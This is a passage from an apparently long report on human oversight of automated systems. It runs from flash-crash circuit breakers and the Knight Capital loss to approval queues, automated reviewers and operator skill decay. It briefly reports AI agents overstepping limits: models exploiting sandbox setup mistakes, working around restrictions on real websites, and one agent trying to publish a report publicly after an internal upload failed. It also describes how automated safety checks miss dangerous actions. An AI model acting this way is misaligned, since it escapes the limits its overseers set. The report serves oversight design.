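The large sale's role is also uncertain. Berman notes that the firm sold half of the contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, and that its individual sales did not coincide with all the price moves. In Berman's account, the sale did damage by changing how other traders behaved. The program's settings are less uncertain. The same firm had once sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May it used a program without price or time limits.

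### How separate pauses made the fall worse

Many individual shares reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, and some shares traded for a penny or less. When Berman's team asked trading firms why they had not bought at such prices, the firms said they had reached their own limits on risk, losses and holdings, and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Many had therefore cut back or stopped trading, some automatically.

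Each firm had good reason to stop, since a firm that doubts its data should not trade on it. But a market needs buyers, and these safeguards removed them at different times and in different ways. Berman compares the result to a stadium, where everyone can see if the whole crowd sits or the whole crowd stands, but some people can't if half sit and half stand.

Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The exchanges cancelled only trades priced more than 60% away from their level just before the crash, so someone who sold at a 50% loss had to bear it.

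### Circuit breakers and price bands

A pause that applies to everyone at once avoids the stadium problem. The United States already had market-wide pauses, known as circuit breakers, but they took effect only if the Dow fell by 10%, and on 6 May it fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because falls of that size did not trigger a pause after 2:30 pm.

The SEC and the exchanges first added pauses for individual shares, then replaced them with price bands, and also lowered the thresholds for the whole market:

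| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause, from June 2010 | The price moves 10% or more within five minutes | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Single-stock price bands, from April 2013 | The price reaches a band around its average over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, and wider for shares worth $3 or less | Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes |
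| Market-wide circuit breaker, from April 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| The same | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The pause stops trading after a bad trade has moved the price, while the bands prevent the trade. Berman supported bands for this reason and because they let a price recover without a halt. But bands do nothing about a program that sells too fast, and Berman warned that they treat only the symptom.

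Thresholds set too close together can hasten the fall they are meant to stop, as happened in China. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in the main share index and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and when trading resumed, it reached 7% within minutes. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry before the market shut, and this rush of selling helped trigger the second halt. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. The first two American thresholds are further apart, at 7% and 13%. In March 2020 the S&P 500 reached the first on four days and never reached the second, although that does not prove that the pauses stopped the falls.

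Price bands also caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when they led to 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a collection of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That is hard when trading in some of the shares has stopped, and many funds' prices fell well below that value.

### Knight Capital

Exchange rules protect the market from sudden price moves. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to the brokers that send orders to the exchanges. A broker must have automatic controls that block an order if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, if its price or size is clearly wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another. The broker chooses the thresholds, but it must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

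This rule was already in force when Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update of the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted, but Knight had since moved the part that kept count, so it kept sending them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

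Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in others it had sold. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the program almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

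The staff also did not know what to stop. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but the emails were not designed as alerts and hardly anyone read them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the program kept sending orders. They guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

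Knight's staff could have disconnected the program from the market without first diagnosing the fault. That would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but the program was losing about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A workable rule might be to disconnect the program whenever it has bought more shares than customers ordered, and to look for the cause afterwards.

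Knight's reviews had missed all this because its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. Ten months earlier, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had fixed only that system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) describes the case as the first enforcement of the market access rule.

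### The reversibility test

Limits also block useful work, so people usually decide where a limit is worthwhile by asking whether the action can be undone. If it can, the machine may act first and people may review it later, but an action that can't be undone needs a strict limit or a person's approval. The Cipher Brief also distinguishes actions by whether their effects stay contained and whether those effects are narrow or broad.

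An action is reversible only for a certain time, so the test is

time to notice the mistake + time to undo it < time for which undoing is possible

A mail system that keeps deleted messages for 30 days gives the owner time to recover a wrongly deleted one if they check the deleted folder every week. If they go away for five weeks, messages deleted in the first few days will be gone before they return.

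| Action | Can people undo it in time? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes, at no cost | Act first |
| Deleting an email that the system keeps for 30 days | Yes, if someone checks | Act first, with a weekly check |
| Buying 100 shares | Usually, at a small cost | Act first, with a cap on the total |
| Sending a medical record to an outside address | No | Wait for a person |
| Shooting down an incoming missile | No, and there may be no time to ask | Strict limits on place, time and target, as in the rules for defensive weapons |

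The hardest cases are those where each action passes the test but their combined effect does not. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, and it could have reversed any one of them with an opposite trade, probably for a few dollars. It could not cheaply reverse all 4 million, because its own trading had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A designer therefore has to apply the test both to each action and to the combined effect of everything the machine could do before someone notices.

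An organisation can set a rate cap based on the largest loss it can tolerate. If each mistake costs *c*, the machine can act *r* times an hour and people need *T* hours to notice and stop it, the most the organisation can lose is *r* × *c* × *T*. Suppose an agent gives customers refunds of up to £50, and a manager would notice a fault and stop the agent within three hours. If the company can tolerate a loss of £3,000, the agent may make 20 refunds an hour. If the manager checks only once a day, the company must lower the cap to two an hour or accept a larger loss.

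Such a cap does not catch small mistakes that add up over time. An agent that wrongly refunds £10 ten times a day stays far below the cap but costs the company £36,500 a year. Only regular checks on a sample of refunds or a comparison with past years would show the pattern.

Other people's reactions can also make an action irreversible. After the 2010 crash, a trader might have bought shares at a very low price and resold them before the exchange cancelled the purchase. The trader would then have owed shares they no longer had. Sharing information is even harder to reverse, since an agent can delete a message it sent to the wrong person but cannot make that person forget it. Waiting can be irreversible too, as when an agent holds a tax return for approval until the deadline has passed.

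### Limits on AI agents

Developers can apply the same controls to an AI agent as to a trading program, but an agent's actions are more varied, so a list of permitted actions is harder to write. Developers often begin by restricting where the agent works. In a sandbox, a computing environment walled off from other systems, an agent can run code and change files without affecting anything outside. The developer can undo most of the agent's actions at once by discarding the environment.

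A limit has to block what the developer thinks it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of records from the company's recent internal evaluations. The search found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had used various mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes. None of these cases compromised an outside system. The mistakes resemble Knight's $2 million limit, which had been set but was not connected to anything.

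In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to the US government. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, is improving its monitoring, and plans to report on model behaviour more often, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Because the suspension is a broad limit, the company learns less from its evaluations about how a model behaves with internet access, but nobody has to predict which website a model might misuse.

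Another approach is to train the model itself to respect limits. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bans its models from certain actions. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links it to growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI. Microsoft has asked for comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*), so the wording may change.

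There is no evidence yet on whether models will follow the code. Even a well-trained model may misread a rule or lose track of it, as Summer Yue's email agent did, so a ban still needs permissions that enforce it. Training the model on the rule still helps with the many harmful actions that nobody thought to block.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent halfway can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and someone stops it after 4,000. If it deletes each record from the old database as it goes, neither database is complete. It is safer for the agent to copy all the records, check the copies, and only then switch the company to the new database in a single step. Stopping the agent before the switch wastes only some copying. If the company keeps the old database for a month,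 it can also reverse the switch during that time.

The stop has to end everything the agent has started, including any work it gave to other agents or scheduled for later, which can continue after the main program ends. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and permissions is often more reliable than telling it to stop, because it works even if the agent ignores the message. Anthropic's sandboxes also have an automatic stop, which blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

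For the refund agent, the whole set of controls might look like this:

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Refund an existing order to the card that paid for it |
| Caps | £50 a refund, 20 refunds an hour |
| Automatic pause | A second refund for the same order, or five refunds to one card in a day |
| Safe state | No new refunds; requests wait in a queue for staff |
| Stop | The duty manager can withdraw the agent's access to payments, from a phone, without asking anyone |

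These numbers are invented, and a company would have to adjust its own. It could run the rules on last year's refunds to see how often they would have paused the agent needlessly. It should also test the stop while the agent is working, since the simplest test would have shown that Knight's $2 million limit didn't work.

### When no one controls all the limits

A company can set limits for its own agents but not for those it deals with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each step, there are more necessary controls that no single company can put in place by itself.

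Stock trading firms compete and don't know each other's limits, but they all trade through exchanges that can pause everyone together. Agents on the open internet have no equivalent. If 500 companies each cap their agent at 100 requests an hour to the same booking site, the site can still receive 50,000 requests an hour. Only the site can see the total. It can refuse the excess, but if every agent retries after exactly ten minutes, they will all return at once. Engineers usually prevent this by making each program wait a random time before retrying, which works only if most of the companies do it.

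## Approving machine actions without overloading the approver

When a refund agent reaches its hourly cap, further requests wait in a queue for staff. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a medical record to an outside address, wait there too. Making a machine wait is easy, but it is harder to keep requests few enough for the approver to read each one properly. An organisation therefore has to start by working out how many requests its staff can handle.

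### How many machines one person can serve

Researchers who study people controlling several robots at once, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of machines that one person can keep running the fan-out. In its simplest form:

fan-out = (time a machine runs alone + time it needs from a person) ÷ time it needs from a person

If a coding agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is (45 + 5) ÷ 5 = 10. While the person deals with one agent, the other nine keep working.

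Under the formula, one person could run more agents if each agent worked alone for longer or needed less attention when it stopped. The fan-out would rise to 19 if an agent could work alone for 90 minutes, or if it still stopped every 45 minutes but explained itself clearly enough to need only two and a half minutes of attention.

Ten agents is the most one person can handle, because if each needs 5 minutes in every 50, together they take up all of the person's time. The formula assumes that each agent stops just as the person becomes free. If the times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution usually assumed in queueing theory, each agent waits about ten extra minutes for attention in every cycle, even though the person is idle for a sixth of the time. With five agents, the wait falls below three minutes.

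The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to remember what an agent was doing, or to notice that it has stopped. In a 2008 simulation of one operator controlling several drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays. Their estimates of how many drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

The formula also doesn't account for whether five minutes is long enough to find a mistake. If the person spends one minute on each agent instead of five, the fan-out rises from 10 to 46, which counts as an improvement under the formula.

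### How delays grow

Fan-out suits agents that need long, regular check-ins. For a stream of short approvals, a queue is a better model. Someone who takes 30 seconds per approval can handle 120 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, the average delay between a request and its answer is

average delay = 1 hour ÷ (requests the person can handle in an hour − requests that arrive in an hour)

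| Requests an hour | Share of the person's time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 30 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | Grows for as long as the requests keep coming |

Going from 60 requests an hour to 110 nearly doubles the work but makes the delay six times as long, because the time the person has free to clear a sudden burst falls from 30 minutes of each hour to five.

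The time required for a decision includes this delay. Suppose an approval takes 30 seconds and the answer must come within five minutes. On average, the person easily meets that deadline at 60 requests an hour but misses it at 110.

The model is crude. It assumes that the person never takes a break and answers requests in the order they arrive, and that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. In practice, an agent waiting for an answer often stops working and sends no more requests. Less variation in review times would also shorten the delay. If every approval took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay at 110 requests an hour would be a little over three minutes.

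A more serious problem is that the model holds review time constant, but real people can shorten a queue by reading less of each request. The delay then stays short, and nothing on the screen shows that the reviews have become worthless. Reid and colleagues call this failure oversight saturation and note that it can be present long before anything goes visibly wrong, and gets worse as the number of agents grows.

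### Agents and attention at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce shows how far agents' output can exceed what people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. That ratio counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run fully on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

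The study estimated how long one person would need just to read what their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not keep up even without sleeping. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day reading would get through less than 2% of the material.

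Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of what an agent writes is intermediate working, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the work is right. The 424 hours are therefore not an estimate of how long proper review would take. Still, with that much output, engineers at Anthropic must be choosing what to look at, whether or not anyone has planned how.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude. If that is typical of each session, starting more agents would mostly add to the queue of agents waiting for input. But some of this waiting may be harmless, such as when an employee leaves a session open overnight. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

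Agents also gave little indication of which requests were urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. An approver who takes such requests in order will leave urgent ones waiting behind trivial ones, so some employees built an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This kind of management work took the largest share in infrastructure teams, at 29%.

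Anthropic makes the agents and encourages its staff to use them for everything, so most companies probably have fewer agent actions to approve for now. Anthropic also conducted the study itself and included no other company.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default to approve each command and edit. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so one prompt every two minutes would mean 600 decisions a week.

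As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages).

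Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users are watching for danger. Someone who approves every action can object at the next prompt instead of interrupting, so switching the prompts off would raise interruptions even if the user paid no closer attention. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly about getting the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to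 keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

People were less involved in complex tasks, where one might want them more involved. Across companies that build products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

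The agent's own questions fill part of the gap. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These percentages are approximate because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not read the underlying sessions for privacy reasons.

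### A test with planted dangerous commands

Usage records show how often people approve requests, but not whether they should have. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and those approvals could all be correct. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To measure the quality of review, someone has to plant requests that a reviewer should refuse.

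Anthropic commissioned such a test before changing Claude Code's default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes it:

1. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study.
2. They worked in an environment built for the study, and not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.
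3. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.
4. An automated check, in which an AI model judges whether an action is safe and authorised, reviewed the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

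The results also show what a person would have added as a second reviewer:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The automated check alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that to 943. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, which is lower than their overall rate, perhaps because those commands were the hardest to recognise. A useful second reader of mammograms, by contrast, catches cancers that the first reader missed.

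The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have expected the agent to be right (automation bias). Fewer prompts would probably help, but on these figures would not be enough to make the testers reliable reviewers.

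### How much weight the test can bear

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. By its own count, the teams and businesses that adopted automatic review complete about 25% more code changes. An independent group could repeat the test with only a coding agent and a harmless fake prompt. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposed public measures of how well people and systems oversee its agents. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

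The artificial setting probably lowered the human score, because testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed a project that existed only for the study. A developer who sees an agent about to delete their own work has more reason to read the prompt. The comparison between early and late prompts is also less reliable than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who get through more than 50 prompts in a session may be the ones who click quickly.

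The automated check's score is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%. The published results of the test do not include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. In an earlier evaluation on ordinary work at Anthropic, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This data has a different weakness, which is that users chose their own settings, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sample also covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had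 agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm.

The test also does not show that people cannot stop a harmful action. In July 2026, a human maintainer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution to a software project during a UK AI Security Institute test. A reviewer who knows the project, has time to read the contribution and has the authority to refuse it is in a very different position from someone answering their fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon.

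The evidence is good enough to reject frequent approval prompts as the main protection against dangerous commands. It is weaker on how well a careful reviewer would handle a few important requests, because nobody in the study was given that task. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce the load is to stop asking the approver about actions that can do little harm. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read and search files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the user's project, since version control can restore them. Only the remaining actions, such as running commands or sending data over the internet, go to the automated check. A sandbox removes more requests, but someone has to configure it for each new tool, and it fails if the agent needs access to anything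 outside the sandbox.

If designers do not remove unnecessary prompts, users will, and they tend to remove too many. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

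A good rule is narrow enough that its author can predict what it permits. "Run the program that tidies code layout" meets this standard, but "run any script" is too broad. Automatic mode therefore ignores the broadest user-written rules.

### Approving plans

Another way to ask less often is to have the agent propose a plan for the user to approve as a whole. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

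A reviewer can judge a plan more easily than a single command. Suppose an agent that is moving customer records asks for permission to delete 10,000 of them from the old database. The reviewer cannot tell from that command whether the agent has copied the records first. If the agent submits a plan that lists each step, the reviewer can see whether it will copy the records and check the copies before deleting the originals.

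The 39% does not prove that people catch more danger this way. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and the August test planted no dangerous plans. An experiment that planted some would provide better evidence than the usage figures.

Plans also omit what the agent will do when a step fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it started to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An employee who had approved the internal upload would not have approved publication. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions named in the plan, and software outside the agent has to detect when the agent departs from it.

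### Ranking requests by stakes

Of the requests that still need a decision, Reid and colleagues would have people review only those that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, that affect the outside world, or about which the system has low confidence. Automated rules would handle the rest.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the reviewer's load. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour would have 8 to review. If each review took three minutes, one reviewer would spend 24 minutes of every hour on them.

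The saving depends on sorting actions correctly. Claude estimated the 0.8% by looking at individual actions, which can miss damage that builds up over many of them, like the losses from Knight Capital's small trades. A sorting mistake is also worse than a reviewing mistake, because no person ever sees a dangerous action that was classified as low-risk. Someone should regularly check a random sample of the actions classified this way.

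Requests should be ranked by urgency separately from risk. Restarting a failed payment system may be low-risk but urgent, while deleting an old archive is risky but can wait until tomorrow. If a single ranking covers both urgency and risk, one of these requests will get the wrong treatment. The approver should see requests in order of deadline and spend more time on those with higher stakes.

### Letting a machine review first

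An automated reviewer can handle many more requests than a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decisions. A quick first pass allows most actions and flags anything doubtful. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. If it blocks one, the agent has to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop for human input.

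The two passes trade one kind of mistake for another:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check, so these figures do not describe the version in the August test.

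In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check might let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never agreed to. People also misjudge what each other's instructions allow, and a better model may still do so when an instruction is vague.

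Automated review also changes what the person sees. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who reviews them all sees one dangerous request in every 1,000. If an automated check with the error rates of both passes goes first and sends everything it blocks to the person, the person sees about 40 harmless requests and 8 dangerous ones, so about one in six should be refused. Someone who expects to find problems that often has a reason to read carefully.

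However, the other two dangerous requests run without anyone seeing them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. Anthropic describes its check as a clear improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully reviewed every action.

Reid and colleagues warn that an AI reviewing another AI can make the same errors as the system it is judging, or defer to it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which removes one way for an error to spread, but the agent and the reviewer may still misread an instruction in the same way. For the most serious actions, a fixed rule that no model can reinterpret is safer. Claude Code's automatic mode has some near-absolute prohibitions of this kind, for example on sending a user's code or passwords to outside destinations, but an AI model still has to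 recognise when they apply.

### A limit on the reviewer's load

These choices work best together. Suppose a company's coding agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and one person is responsible for approving them:

| Change | Requests an hour that reach the person |
|---|---|
| Agents ask about every action | 1,000 |
| Agents read files and work in a sandbox without asking | 150 |
| Ten plans replace 90 of the single requests | 70 |
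| An automated check settles 50 of the 52 single actions that people could reverse | 20 |

At 30 seconds each, the original 1,000 requests would keep more than eight people busy without a break. The last 20 are 10 plans, 8 irreversible actions and 2 that the automated check could not settle. If the person spends an average of 90 seconds on each, they are busy for half the hour, and the queue formula gives an average delay of three minutes. The numbers are invented, but a company can replace them with figures from its own records.

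The company then has to keep the load there, because someone will be tempted to fill any spare time by starting more agents. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk, along with records of how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they refuse. The company should compare these records, because a queue that stays short while the number of requests doubles may only mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. A drop in time per review from 90 seconds to 10 would reveal this. Planted errors, like those in Anthropic's test, show whether the reviewer still catches mistakes.

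When the load passes the maximum, the machines should wait. The company can pause the least important agents, slow the rest or bring in another reviewer. If the requests in the example rose to 40 an hour, the person would be at full capacity and the queue would keep growing. Pausing a third of the agents would cut the requests to about 27 an hour and the average delay to under five minutes, without shortening any review.

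## Keeping supervisors able to step in, and testing that they can

A reviewer with a manageable queue has time to read each request, but may still be unable to judge it or to take over when the machine fails. People keep these abilities by using them, and automation gives them fewer chances to practise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft.

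### Bainbridge's argument

1. Designers usually follow leftover allocation, so the machine does the routine work and people watch it and handle the unusual cases.
2. The routine work was also practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for years may control it like a beginner again.
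3. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. Someone who takes over suddenly has no current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, and have less.

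Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens, because companies install computers to make decisions faster and better than operators can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

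Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least experience. This need can go unnoticed for years if a new system's first supervisors used to do the work by hand.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but researchers have since tested parts of it. A supervisor may have lost track of the situation, may not be checking the machine, or may no longer know how to do the work. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better display can help a supervisor who has lost track of the situation, but not one who has forgotten how to do the work.

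### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Some participants decided for themselves, some shared the decision with the program and some left it entirely to it. Those who kept more control lost less awareness of the situation. When the program failed, participants with less awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people went from working things out to passively receiving an answer.

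*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment with 30 participants. Having a computer carry out people's decisions helped in normal conditions but made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. Endsley adds in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that people recovered most slowly when they had lined up tasks for the computer well in advance. Someone who approves an AI agent's twenty-step plan and turns to other work is in a similar position.

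Endsley also describes how an airline crew lost track of an automated flight near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew set the flight computer to go directly to "R", which on their chart meant a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their route, still descending, and hit a mountain, killing 159 people. The computer's display showed the programmed route clearly but not the height of the ground.

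Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although the people concerned are often formally on the loop.

### Not checking the machine

A supervisor may fail to look at the evidence, or may look and still accept the machine's answer. Vigilance research mostly concerns the failure to look.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. People without pilot training used a flight simulator in which they had to keep on target, manage fuel and check the engines for faults. When they did all three tasks by hand, they detected over 70% of the engine faults. When an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. Their detection rate did not fall when supervising the system was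 their only task. This suggests that people stop checking an automatic system when they have other work to do, and people usually automate a task to make time for other work.

Boredom may have a similar effect over longer periods. Gouraud and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when automation was high and they weren't interacting with the system. They also cite a review of aviation incident reports, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. That figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covers only the suspected cases.

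Automation bias can also affect people who do look. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulator with or without a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments were reliable and contradicted it. The same tendency may partly explain why the 1,053 testers in the Anthropic study approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

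### Losing the skill

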